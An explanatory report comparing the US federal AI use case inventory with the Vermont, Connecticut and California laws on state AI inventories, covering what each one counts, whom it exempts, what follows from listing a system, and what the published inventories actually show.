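# US state government AI inventories compared with the federal AI use case inventory

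## What a government AI inventory is and how the federal one works

A government AI inventory is an official list of the AI or automated decision systems a government uses. It records a fixed set of facts about each system, such as what it does, which office runs it and who supplied it. US federal agencies have had to keep such lists since an executive order of December 2020. Vermont passed a law covering its own government in 2022, and Connecticut and California did the same in 2023. The four schemes differ in what they count, whom they exempt, and what an agency must do once a system is listed.

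Several groups use the inventories. When Congress wrote the federal inventory requirement into law, it intended the inventories for the public, companies hoping to sell to the government, and agencies looking for uses they had in common. Agencies also keep them for their own managers. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, says its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* is meant to help it understand how AI is entering its workforce. Auditors also use the inventories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compared the early inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the federal rules and told 15 of them to fix theirs. If an algorithm helped score someone's loan or visa application, the inventory may be the only public sign that the algorithm exists.

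### Use cases and systems

The federal AI inventory counts use cases, not systems. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the reporting rules, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public.

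If an agency buys one chatbot and its staff use it for ten purposes, a list of systems has one entry for it, while a list of use cases can have ten. The difference matters because the risk comes mostly from the purpose. The same program might summarize press clippings in one office and asylum interviews in another, and only a list organized by purpose would record these uses separately.

A list of systems is easier to check than a list of use cases, because contracts and license records name products and an auditor can compare them with the list. Purchase records don't show when an office starts using its chatbot for a new purpose, such as sorting complaints. Use-case counts also depend on how officials separate one purpose from another, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that some offices are unsure what to report and in how much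 detail. There is therefore no simple way to convert the roughly 3,600 use cases in the 2025 federal inventory into a number of systems.

### The legal basis, and when it runs out

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump issued on December 3, 2020, created the federal inventory requirement. According to govCDOIQ's *Federal AI Use Case Repository*, agencies had to list their current and planned uses of AI, excluding classified and sensitive ones, and share the lists with each other and the public as far as practicable.

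Congress made this a statutory duty two years later in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023. The text is in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director* section. OMB's director must require every agency head to keep an inventory, starting within 60 days of the act's enactment on December 23, 2022, and "continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". The duty therefore ends around February 2028. If agencies keep to their present calendar, the 2027 inventory will probably be the last that Congress requires.

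The executive order and OMB's rules have no such date, but a president or an OMB director can withdraw them without asking Congress. President Trump did something similar in January 2025, when he rescinded President Biden's main order on AI, according to GAO. OMB then replaced the memorandum that governed agencies' use of AI. The inventory continued, but a statute required it at the time.

Another law, the AI in Government Act of 2020, remains in effect longer. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* page cites it as part of the legal basis for the Fed's list. The cited provisions cover OMB's guidance and agencies' published plans for complying with it, but do not require agencies to keep an inventory.

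OMB's memoranda supply most of the working detail. A law-review article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), calls such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures that officials can follow. OMB's memorandum of March 2024, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (M-24-10), set minimum risk practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Its replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 3, 2025), kept that structure but merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, high-impact AI, with a different test for what belongs in it.

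### The 2025 reporting cycle

Federal agencies were due to publish their AI inventories by December 2, 2025, but the administration postponed the deadline after a 43-day government shutdown, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 22, 2025 | Agencies submit their inventories to OMB |
| January 28, 2026 | Agencies post public versions on their websites |
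| April 3, 2026 | High-impact uses must meet the minimum practices; agencies publish summaries of any waivers |
| April 2026 | OMB publishes the combined file |

The inventory requirement covers executive departments, government corporations and, unlike the 2020 order, independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve. An agency that uses no AI must tell OMB and post a notice saying so. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the risk practices, but OMB still expects the Defense Department to apply them to its high-impact AI outside national security systems.

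**What counts as AI.** OMB's definition covers machine learning of any complexity, with or without a human in the loop. It excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so a hand-coded eligibility formula can determine who gets a benefit and still fall outside the federal inventory. This matters when comparing the inventory with laws about "automated decision systems", a term that need not involve machine learning.

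Agencies list AI uses that are in development, in pilot, or in operation, and they keep retired uses on the list for one more year. They include tools they built and tools they bought, even when the AI is a small part of a larger program. They leave out basic and applied research unless it aims to produce a tool for the agency's own use, has an approved agreement to move into operations, or already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals. OMB told agencies to include a use when in doubt.

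**What each entry contains.** The 2025 form has 23 general fields, though not every use case must answer all of them. They cover:

- the name of the use, the office responsible and the stage of development
- the problem the AI should solve, the expected benefits and the system's outputs
- the vendor, if there is one, and whether the system has security authorization
- the data used to train or evaluate the model, and any personal information involved
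- demographic variables that the model uses explicitly
- links to open data, source code and the privacy assessment, where these are public

Another field records whether the use is high-impact. If it is, and the system is fully deployed, the agency answers nine more questions about testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safes, appeals and public feedback. Most are multiple choice. The inventory can show that an agency completed an impact assessment, but the form has no field for the assessment itself.

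OMB lets agencies consolidate their reporting on ordinary commercial AI tools. It listed 20 common uses, including transcribing meetings, sorting email, writing code, summarizing long reports and unlocking phones by face recognition. Agencies can report each one once, no matter how many offices use AI for it. OMB reasoned that listing every instance separately would be impracticable, but that the statute does not allow agencies to omit them entirely. Any high-impact use still needs its own entry.

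The shortcut is sensible, but it changes what the inventory measures. "Generating first drafts of documents" is broad enough to cover much of what office staff do with a chatbot, so the federal list no longer distinguishes between the purposes of such uses. Some agencies report slightly more than required. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* comes with a second spreadsheet that estimates the number of licenses in each category.

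Agencies post their lists as machine-readable files, which are combined into one. They may withhold a use where the law allows it, such as under a Freedom of Information Act exemption, but if only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest. OMB does not let agencies withhold a use just because the public never deals with the tool or because disclosure would be embarrassing.

Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that OMB builds the combined inventory from the lists that agencies have posted publicly. A use withheld from an agency's website should therefore also be missing from the combined file, even though OMB has a record of it. The file is also a snapshot, so it can miss later changes to agency lists. EPA, for example, first posted its 2025 list on February 10, 2026, but its current spreadsheet dates from May 4, some weeks after OMB's compilation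 came out.

As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventory, though they may well exist. The 2025 instructions first circulated inside the government, in a version dated June 27, and became public knowledge because a reporter obtained a copy, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*. For now, the 2025 rules are the best guide to the system.

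### High-impact AI and the duties that come with it

Listing a use costs an agency some paperwork. Marking it high-impact obliges the agency to control it. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or entity
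- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

OMB added 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, risk assessments of foreign travelers, fraud detection in government services, and federal hiring. An agency can rebut the presumption by having an official write down why the use does not meet the definition and notify the agency's chief AI officer, who must show the determination to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary.

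Nearly every argument about the high-impact category concerns the words "principal basis". The 2024 test, whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, was plainly wider. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it plays a part in one. So far the new wording has changed the classification of fewer uses than one might expect. Among the uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 85% of those flagged under the old test kept a high-impact label under the new one. Thirty-two lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis.

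The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, supported that reading in August 2026 when it advised that AI which helps evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) explains the reasoning. Under M-25-21, human oversight does not by itself take a use out of the category. But if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, the office considers that review to be the basis for the decision. The office's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that agencies had been too cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool which assesses candidates and makes recommendations will heavily influence who gets hired, and will now escape the safeguards. The objection seems right,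 at least for the inventory. The form has no field for how closely anyone checks the output, so readers cannot tell whether an official reviewed it or just signed off.

For uses that do carry the label, OMB requires seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment, in ways that reflect expected real-world results, and plan for the risks. An agency without access to a vendor's code can test by querying the system and studying its answers.
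2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment and keep it up to date. It covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. It also needs comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.
3. Monitor the system in use for poor performance and adverse effects.
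4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, again where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days to comply, until April 3, 2026. After that, they had to stop using the AI function in any noncompliant high-impact system. Around the deadline, several agencies revised their inventories, some by adding detail and some by removing the high-impact label, which also removes the obligation to comply.

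An agency can lawfully forgo the practices in two cases. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer has certified them, and people can opt out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate that power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must recertify it every year. The agency must publish how many practices it has waived, even when the use is secret.

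The government enforces the inventory rules internally. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an untested system has no claim under it. Mostly, OMB and auditors have to catch missing entries and doubtful labels. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that an inspector general found a fraud-detection pilot missing from the Small Business Administration's list and disputed managers' view that it was not high-impact.

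## What the Vermont, Connecticut and California laws require

Each state required its inventory in a short statute and left the detailed instructions to the agency that compiles the list, so the statutory definitions are important. Vermont's law covers any algorithm that supports a decision, and Connecticut's covers any system that uses AI. California's law is limited to systems that bear on decisions with serious consequences for people.

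### Which systems count

Vermont's Act 132 of 2022 covers automated decision systems whether or not they use AI. The Vermont General Assembly's *Automated decision system; State procurement; inventory*, the codified text, defines such a system as any algorithm that "uses data-based analytics to make or support government decisions, judgments, or conclusions", and an algorithm as any computerized set of steps for a task. Vermont's inventory can therefore include a hand-coded eligibility formula, which falls outside the federal inventory. Read literally, the definition can also cover a spreadsheet that ranks grant applications. Its main limit is the phrase "data-based analytics", which the act does not define.

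The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (SB 1103, Public Act 23-16, 2023) defines AI to include systems that learn from data, systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, and systems designed to think like a human or "act rationally". The definition also covers techniques, such as machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task. A transcription tool therefore belongs in Connecticut's inventory even if no decision depends on it. A hand-coded formula probably does not, though "act rationally" is vague enough to leave room for disagreement.

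California's AB 302 of 2023 applies two tests, which appear in Justia's *Section 11546.45.5* (2024), a copy of the state code. First, the software must be an automated decision system, meaning a process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. The process must also assist or replace human discretion and materially affect people. Spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases do not count. Second, the system must be high-risk, meaning the decisions it assists or replaces have "a legal or similarly significant effect". The law's examples are criminal justice and access to housing, education, employment, credit and health care.

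California's category covers a narrow range of decisions, but a system qualifies if it merely assists one of them. The federal high-impact label requires the system's output to be a principal basis for the decision. On paper, a tool that ranks job applicants for a human recruiter is high-risk in California even if the recruiter reads every file. But an official could argue that some systems fall outside the category, for example because a program applying fixed rules replaces no discretion, or because a chatbot's five-page case summary is not "simplified output".

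The laws also differ on when a system must be listed. Connecticut requires only systems in use to be listed. Vermont also includes systems that the government is developing or buying, and California includes all of these plus proposed systems. Legislators in Vermont and California could therefore learn of a system in time to object to it.

### Which bodies the laws cover

Vermont's inventory covers executive branch agencies, under a definition in *Agency of Digital Services*, the Vermont General Assembly's chapter of law on the state's technology agency. The courts and the legislature are exempt.

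Connecticut's main inventory also covers executive branch agencies, but the state's Judicial Department must keep its own list with the same four facts about each system. The Vermont and California laws don't cover the courts, where software might inform decisions on bail or sentencing.

California's law has the most complicated scope. It covers state offices, departments, divisions and bureaus, the California State University, the Board of Parole Hearings, and licensing bodies under the Department of Consumer Affairs. It exempts the University of California, the legislature, the courts and all other boards. The exemption for boards leaves out much of the state's regulatory apparatus, because "board" includes any commission, council or authority of more than one person whose members the governor or the legislature appoints.

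None of the three laws covers cities, counties or school districts, so a local police department's face recognition system would not appear in any of these inventories.

### What each entry must contain

The required facts reflect different ideas of what an inventory is for:

- **Vermont** asks for the name and vendor; the system's capabilities; the data it takes in and produces; its bias testing; its purpose and the decisions it affects; data security and sharing; and its costs, savings and funding.
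- **Connecticut** originally asked for the name and vendor; the general capabilities and uses; whether the system made, informed or materially supported a decision; and whether it had an impact assessment before implementation.
- **California** asks for the decisions the system can support and the benefits; the alternatives; any research on how well the system and the alternatives work; the categories of data it uses; and the measures against risks such as bias and cyberattack.

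Vermont's list of required information is the most thorough. Each entry must cover the system's "reasonably foreseeable capabilities" beyond the agency's planned use. This partly makes up for the inventory counting systems instead of uses. The entry must also state whether the system can act independently and how its decisions affect residents. For bias, it must state that an independent third party has tested the system, that the system has a known bias, or that it is untested. Vermont also asks about free products from vendors, a common way for offices to get software without a purchase.

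California's questions would help a legislator decide whether the state should use a system at all, but the statute does not require the system's name or vendor. The California Department of Technology (CDT), which compiles the inventory, can ask for them but does not have to. Agencies must also report risk measures "if any", so an agency can comply by reporting that it has none.

The four facts Connecticut requires are easy to collect. One is whether the system had an impact assessment before it was implemented. Since February 2024 the state has barred agencies from implementing an AI system without one, so an agency that answers "no" for a system it introduced after that date is publishing evidence that it broke the law. That makes the answer useful to the public, but it also gives agencies a reason to interpret "artificial intelligence" narrowly.

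### Deadlines, publication and end dates

Connecticut's requirements are the simplest of the three. Its Department of Administrative Services had to complete the first inventory by December 31, 2023, and must repeat the inventory every year and publish it on the state's open data portal. The Judicial Department must publish its inventory on its website, and neither requirement has an end date.

Vermont's law sets no date for the first inventory, but it requires the technology agency to include a yearly update in the annual report it submits with the governor's budget request. A general law on agency reports, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires agencies to put those reports online "to the extent practicable". The public therefore gets the inventory as part of a report to legislators, with no requirement for a data file that anyone could sort or compare.

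The Vermont inventory has no end date either, but the report that contains it is less secure. State policy is that periodic reports should lapse after five years unless the legislature amends or renews them, but they expire only when the legislature passes a law ending them, according to FindLaw's *Limitation on distribution and duration of agency reports* (2024). The Vermont General Assembly's *Reports Repeal 2025* (2026) included the technology agency's report in a survey asking a Senate committee which reports to repeal, continue or make permanent. Both chambers then passed H.907, *An act relating to legislative review of reporting requirements* (2026), a bill to sort reports into those groups. If Vermont drops this report, the law will still require an inventory, but not the yearly update.

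California required its Department of Technology to complete the inventory by September 1, 2024, and to report on it to an Assembly committee and a Senate committee by January 1, 2025, and annually after that. This section of state law does not require the department to publish the inventory on a website. The reporting requirement ends on January 1, 2029, so the last report the law clearly requires is the one due on January 1, 2028.

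California's law sets a single date for the inventory but requires a report on it every year. CDT could argue that it only has to survey agencies once and can keep reporting the result, although that would defeat the purpose of an annual report.

| | Vermont | Connecticut | California | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Any algorithm that makes or supports a decision | Any system that employs AI | Systems that assist or replace decisions with significant effects | Each use of AI |
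| Stage | In development, in use or being bought | In use | Proposed, in development, in use or being bought | In development, in pilot, in operation or recently retired |
| Covered bodies | Executive branch | Executive branch; courts keep a separate list | Departments, state university, parole board, some licensing bodies | Executive departments, government corporations, independent regulators |
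| Main exemptions | Courts, legislature | Legislature | University of California, courts, legislature, most boards | Defense Department, intelligence agencies |
| Required facts | Seven groups | Four, then seven from October 2026 | Four groups | 23 general fields, plus nine for deployed high-impact uses |
| First deadline | None | December 31, 2023 | September 1, 2024 | Set by OMB for each cycle |
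| Route to the public | Annual report to the legislature | Open data portal | Annual report to two committees | Agency websites and a combined file |
| End date | None for the inventory | None | January 1, 2029, for reports | About February 2028 for the statutory duty |
| After listing | Review and recommendations | Checks for discrimination | Report only | Minimum practices for high-impact AI |

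### What follows from listing a system

Vermont's Act 132 also created a Division of Artificial Intelligence inside the technology agency to review the systems listed in the inventory. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Division of Artificial Intelligence*, the division examines the inventory for systems that affect residents' constitutional or legal rights and for liabilities that the state might incur. By January 15 each year, it reports to three legislative committees on the extent of AI use, the effects on residents' liberty, finances, livelihood and privacy, and the policies the state needs, including policies for systems that are biased or untested for bias. The division also proposes a state code of ethics for AI. The section gives it no power to stop a system, so its influence depends on whether the agency and the legislators act on its advice.

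Connecticut imposes stronger duties. The 2023 act required the Office of Policy and Management, the governor's budget and planning office, to write policies that prevent unlawful discrimination and unlawful disparate impact by AI systems. Since February 1, 2024:

1. An agency may not implement an AI system until it has assessed the likely impact under those policies.
2. An agency may not implement a system if the agency's head determines that it will cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact.
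3. The Department of Administrative Services must keep assessing systems already in use.

These duties apply to every AI system, whereas the federal government requires impact assessments only for high-impact uses. But the second rule depends on the agency head's judgment, and an agency head who wants the system may be reluctant to find against it. The ongoing assessments are a better safeguard because another department does them. The act requires those assessments to "ensure" there is no discrimination, but it does not specify what should happen if the department finds some in a running system, and it does not expressly give anyone the power to switch a system off.

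In California, the section deliberately requires only the report. *SB 719 (Cabaldon)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to extend the law, describes the goal of AB 302 as transparency about the state's systems before any further regulation of them. This order is reasonable, but it only works if the inventory identifies the systems.

### Omissions

None of the three laws sets a penalty for an agency that leaves a system out. Vermont's act requires the technology agency to make the inventory, Connecticut's requires the Department of Administrative Services to do so, and California's requires CDT to do so. None of these provisions expressly requires other agencies to answer questions from the agency compiling the inventory, or to answer them fully. By contrast, each federal agency head is responsible for the agency's own inventory.

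Whoever compiles the inventory may still have other ways to find a missing system. In theory, Vermont's technology agency is in the best position to do this, since it reviews and approves all information technology activities in state government and its secretary approves technology contracts. It could compare the inventory with those approvals, but this would miss an employee's use of a free chatbot.

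### Other states

Other states have used variations on these designs. Texas passed HB 2060 in 2023 with definitions close to Vermont's, but required each agency to submit its own inventory by July 2024. Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024 is closer to California's law and requires a yearly inventory of systems that use high-risk AI. New York enacted its LOADinG Act, on automated decision-making in government, in December 2024 and added a state AI inventory when it amended the act in 2025. As first enacted, these laws do not follow a common model. They differ on whether to list all systems or only risky ones, and on whether one central body or each agency compiles the inventory.

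### Attempts to change the three laws

All three legislatures considered changes in 2026, but only Connecticut's adopted any.

Vermont's H.752, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the Agency of Digital Services* (2026), failed. Representatives Monique Priestley and Laura Sibilia introduced it to make the inventory a tool for removing bad systems. It would have added five subjects to each entry: foreseeable misuse, health and safety risks, cybersecurity and privacy risks, the use of sensitive personal data, and any procedure for notifying the people affected. The technology agency would have had to ask an office to stop using a system if the inventory showed that the system produced biased results, posed unreasonable safety risks, lacked safeguards against likely misuse or failed to protect personal data.

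The bill would have required the agency to make the request but did not require the office to comply. The pressure to comply would probably have come from publicity, since the agency would have reported its requests to the legislature each year. The bill went to a House committee on January 22, 2026, and the Vermont General Assembly had recorded no hearing on it by April. The two-year session was over by June 24, when state representative Martin LaLonde summarized its legislation in *End of Biennium Report* (2026). The codified inventory law, updated for the 2026 session, contains none of the proposed changes.

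Connecticut enacted SB 5 on May 27, 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). Most of the act concerns private companies, but two sections change the rules for the state's own AI from October 1, 2026. Under the act's text, published as the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), each inventory entry must also give the date of the last impact assessment, whether the system has access to personally identifiable information, and its known risks to individuals, communities and state employees. The Department of Administrative Services must also set definitions, reporting standards and formats for agencies' submissions. The first inventory under these rules is due by December 31, 2026.

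The act also loosens the inventory by requiring the department to include the original four facts and the three new ones only "to the extent practicable based on available data". An agency that never checked whether a system informs decisions can therefore cite missing data to justify leaving that entry blank. The effect will depend on how strictly the department writes its reporting standards.

The other section, which probably matters more, prohibits agencies from using AI to deliver public assistance, or in ways that materially affect people's rights, safety or welfare, unless they follow state policies and standards. "State agency" includes all three branches and public higher education, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) explains. An agency that buys AI technology must complete an impact assessment and post it online at least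 60 days before deployment, though it may redact personal information. Connecticut residents should therefore be able to read the assessment before the system goes live, which the federal inventory does not allow.

The act's usage rules exempt cybersecurity and data analytics tools in which AI is "incidental and not determinative", but its inventory requirement has no such exemption, so some systems will appear on the list without having to meet the usage rules. The act sets no civil penalty for an agency that submits an incomplete inventory, though it does set penalties of up to $1,000 per violation for certain AI developers that mistreat whistleblowers.

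**California's SB 719 became law as a bill about cars, without its earlier AI inventory requirement.** Senator Christopher Cabaldon's earlier version would have required CDT to conduct a new inventory every year and keep reporting until January 1, 2032. This would have settled whether one survey is enough. Cabaldon argued that the legislature needed to keep watch because the state would soon adopt high-risk systems, although CDT's first report had listed none. The Senate passed that version on January 26, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 719* (2026).

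On June 10, legislators "gutted and amended" the bill, replacing its whole text with provisions on connected vehicles (Davis Vanguard, 2026). It became law in that form on June 30 (CalMatters, *SB 719*, 2026), and the 2029 end date for the AI reports remains.

An earlier version of SB 719 would have exempted from the inventory software used only to verify eligibility for social services, provided that the software could approve applicants but not reject them without human review. The idea has some merit, because a wrongful denial usually harms an applicant more than a wrongful approval does. But the exemption would have made it harder for anyone outside the agency to check that staff were reviewing the rejections.

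Cabaldon also tried to regulate the systems directly with SB 1248, which would have barred agencies from basing an adverse decision about services solely on an automated output (California Legislature, *SB 1248 (Cabaldon)*). Several labor groups opposed it, and a Senate committee held the bill in committee on May 14 (LegiScan, *CA SB1248*, 2026).

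## What the published inventories show

Vermont's latest inventory has 26 entries, Connecticut's has 28, California's has eight and the federal government's has 3,611. These totals depend mostly on what each government counts. The entries are more informative than the totals, though their quality varies, even within a single inventory.

### Vermont

Vermont's first inventory, in Nailor's *Report regarding Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Usage* (2022), listed 11 systems. Shawn Nailor, then interim secretary of the state's technology agency, advised legislators to limit the inventory to AI, objecting that the legal definition of an automated decision system covered "numerous apps, algorithms, spreadsheets, and personal productivity tools" that posed little risk.

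Legislators kept the definition, but the agency narrowed its list by leaving out spell checkers, spam filters and the assistants that come with phones. The list still includes some software that isn't AI. The 2026 edition classifies 15 systems as AI, four as rules-based and the other seven as hybrid, "other" or undisclosed. One of the rules-based systems is a tax fraud score, which might not be listed if legislators had taken Nailor's advice.

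Vermont's AI inventory had 16 entries in the Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *ADS 2024 Annual Report* (2024), the same 16 in its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) and 26 in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). The additions include a state chatbot called ChatVT, two legal research assistants, a dictation tool for ambulance crews and two systems that help select trucks for inspection.

Vermont doesn't seem to check old entries in its inventory closely. All four editions list Brainware, a program that sorts documents, as "not yet in use", although the 2022 edition gives its cost as $250,000 a year. Either the state has paid for idle software for three years or nobody has updated the entry. Several fields in the 2026 edition contain only "nan", which data software writes when a cell is empty.

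Vermont's 2022 list gave dollar figures for two systems, Brainware and the security product CrowdStrike Falcon ($780,000). The next three editions all included the same statement that cost information "is still being gathered". Their entries have no line for costs, savings or funding, all of which Vermont's law requires.

By January 2024, Vermont's inventory no longer listed CrowdStrike, and a single entry called "Security Tools" covered the state's defenses against intrusions and malware. The entry gives the vendor only as "Vendors" and doesn't include the number of products. The agency says it leaves out the details to protect the systems. That is a fair concern, but Vermont had already published CrowdStrike's name, and Connecticut still does.

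Of the 26 systems in Vermont's 2026 inventory, 15 are listed as "not tested" for bias and five as "unknown", an answer the law doesn't provide for. One of the five is a model that helps the state choose health benefits for its employees. The agency reports that the models underlying ChatVT and another text generator have known biases, and it refers readers to its guidelines. No entry gives the result of an independent test of the system as Vermont uses it.

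The gap hardly matters for many of these systems. A traffic-sign detector, for example, is unlikely to discriminate. Nailor made a similar point in 2022 and proposed also recording whether anyone monitors each system's results, which the agency's entries omit too.

In 2022 the agency rated the impact of its traffic-sign, pavement and land-cover tools as "direct", while describing their effect on residents as "none". By January 2024 it had changed all three ratings to "indirect", without explanation. The new rating is probably more accurate. But in the 2026 edition the agency rates only two entries as "direct", the security tools and a program that decides when to ask users for a second login step. It rates the tax fraud score as "indirect", even though the score can delay a person's return.

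The labels for automation are not much better. Vermont's law, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines a final decision system as one that decides "without human intervention". Eight entries carry that label, and it fits one of them, a weigh-station system that tells truck drivers whether to pull in or drive on. Staff set the system's parameters, and it then decides based mainly on the carrier's safety rating. But the agency must be wrong to list "policy making" among the final decisions of its land-cover mapping tool.

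### Connecticut

The Connecticut Department of Administrative Services publishes a table with one row per system. As of May 2026 it had 28 rows, many of them for ordinary office software, including Grammarly, Canva, Microsoft Teams and Microsoft Office. Each row lists the system's name, vendor, agency and purpose, plus yes-or-no answers on decisions and impact assessments.

The answers on decisions are hard to believe. Only CrowdStrike has a "yes", although the question also covers systems that merely inform a decision. Several systems with a "no" appear to inform decisions:

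- The Kelmar Fraud Index looks for fraud in claims submitted to the state treasurer's office.
- An automated scoring engine grades students' written answers on optional interim tests. Teachers can accept the score or override it.
- Pyrra searches social media for possible misinformation about elections. Two people review what it finds before anyone decides whether to act.
- Quadient gives customers of the Insurance Department a payment score from A to D, based on how likely they are to pay and when.
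- LexisNexis tools evaluate the risk that a user's identity is false.

Quadient's role in decisions is debatable, since the agency uses its scores for cash forecasts. The scoring engine and Pyrra are clearer cases, because a teacher who accepts the engine's grade has used it to make a decision, and Pyrra's reviewers decide about posts that the software selected.

The most likely explanation is that agencies read the question as asking whether the software acts without a person. CrowdStrike detects and responds to threats in real time, which would explain why it is the exception. A resident who filtered the table for systems involved in decisions would find a cybersecurity product and none of the tools that score people.

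In Connecticut's inventory, all 28 answers in the impact assessment column are "yes". These answers may be true, which would mean that agencies are following the state's 2023 act. But the table has no dates, findings or links to the assessments, so the entry for a fraud score offers no more assurance than the one for Microsoft Teams. Connecticut's new law requires a date in each entry, which will help a little.

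Some descriptions are too short or garbled to use. A Labor Department tool is described as analyzing data "to identify possible UI Claims" (unemployment insurance claims), but a word explaining what kind of claims seems to be missing. The table also lists a BMC product as "BMW Helix" and the video program Vyond as both "Vinod" and "Vynod". Misspelled names make it harder to match the list with contracts.

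### California

California's first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), lists no systems. The department emailed 204 state agencies and received 198 responses (197 according to one passage of the report), none of which reported a high-risk system. Most of the report is instead general advice on the benefits and risks of automated decisions.

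The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, came out in June 2026, about five months after the legal deadline. It lists eight systems from four agencies: six in use, one in development and one discontinued. All four agencies had responded to the first survey, but two campuses of the California State University had not.

**How CDT collected the list.** CDT surveyed 182 agencies this time, largely because it counted the university as one body instead of 24. It excused seven, some of which had reported through a parent agency, and the other 175 responded. CDT then took these steps:

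1. It checked whether the entries that agencies had marked as high-risk were complete.
2. It prepared follow-up questions about whether the automated features were switched on, whether the system materially affected people, in which areas of life, and how staff used the output.
3. It met with the agencies to confirm their answers.
4. It helped agencies amend their responses if they concluded that a system was not high-risk.
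5. It added the confirmed systems to the inventory.

The interviews covered only agencies that had reported a high-risk system, so they could remove entries from the list but were unlikely to add any. An agency that answered "none" could still report a system later in a supplemental response. CDT calls this a "federated governance model", in which each agency decides what to report.

CDT's question about output may also have been too narrow. CDT asked whether staff used a simple output for an immediate decision or a more complex one as part of a fuller review. A score can assist a decision, and so fall under the law, even if a long review follows.

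**What agencies withdrew.** Six agencies withdrew seven entries, and CDT agreed with all of them:

| Agency | System | Main reason for withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Traffic Mobility Insights | Informs broad research, not decisions about individuals |
| Transportation | Vulnerable Roadside Users | Same |
| Institute for Regenerative Medicine | SentinelOne | Cybersecurity tool |
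| Science Center | Avigilon Control Center | Automated features are switched off |
| Finance | Legislative Bill Analysis | No material effect on people |
| Rehabilitation | Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling | Only compiles data |
| Health Care Access and Information | Funding Portal | Does not use AI or data analytics to determine eligibility |

Most of these withdrawals look right, but the last two are less certain. It is odd for a system with "Analytics and Modeling" in its name to only compile data, and the funding portal's explanation does not make clear whether the portal determines eligibility by fixed rules. CDT published a short statement for each withdrawal, so readers can at least question the reasoning.

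Three of the six systems in use belong to California's Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation. COMPAS uses a 74-question interview to assess what treatment or training a prisoner needs. The California Static Risk Assessment predicts reoffending. The third recommends how to respond to parole violations and whether to discharge someone from parole.

The California State University reported two systems. Proctorio monitors students during online exams and flags possible cheating, using face and gaze detection and room audio. Turnitin estimates whether a student used AI to write an assignment. In an unusually candid entry for Turnitin, the university acknowledges that outside studies have found false positives, especially for non-native English speakers, and says a person must review every flagged assignment before any disciplinary action.

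The sixth system in use is an unemployment insurance fraud tool at the Employment Development Department. The Department of Cannabis Control is developing a program that uses an OpenAI model to check whether packaging might appeal to children. The discontinued system was a custom chatbot that one university campus tested for screening job applicants and dropped in October 2025.

The CSRA entry shows how much a good inventory can reveal. The software uses a person's age, gender and criminal record to predict how likely they are to be arrested for a felony within three years of release to parole. It assigns a score from 1, for low risk, to 5, for a high risk of violence.

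People with moderate or high scores often get priority for classes and job training, but a score of 5 excludes a person from the state's community reentry programs and puts them under "High Control" supervision on parole. The score is also an input to two systems, one that recommends sanctions for parole violations and one that recommends discharge, so a wrong score can affect someone for years.

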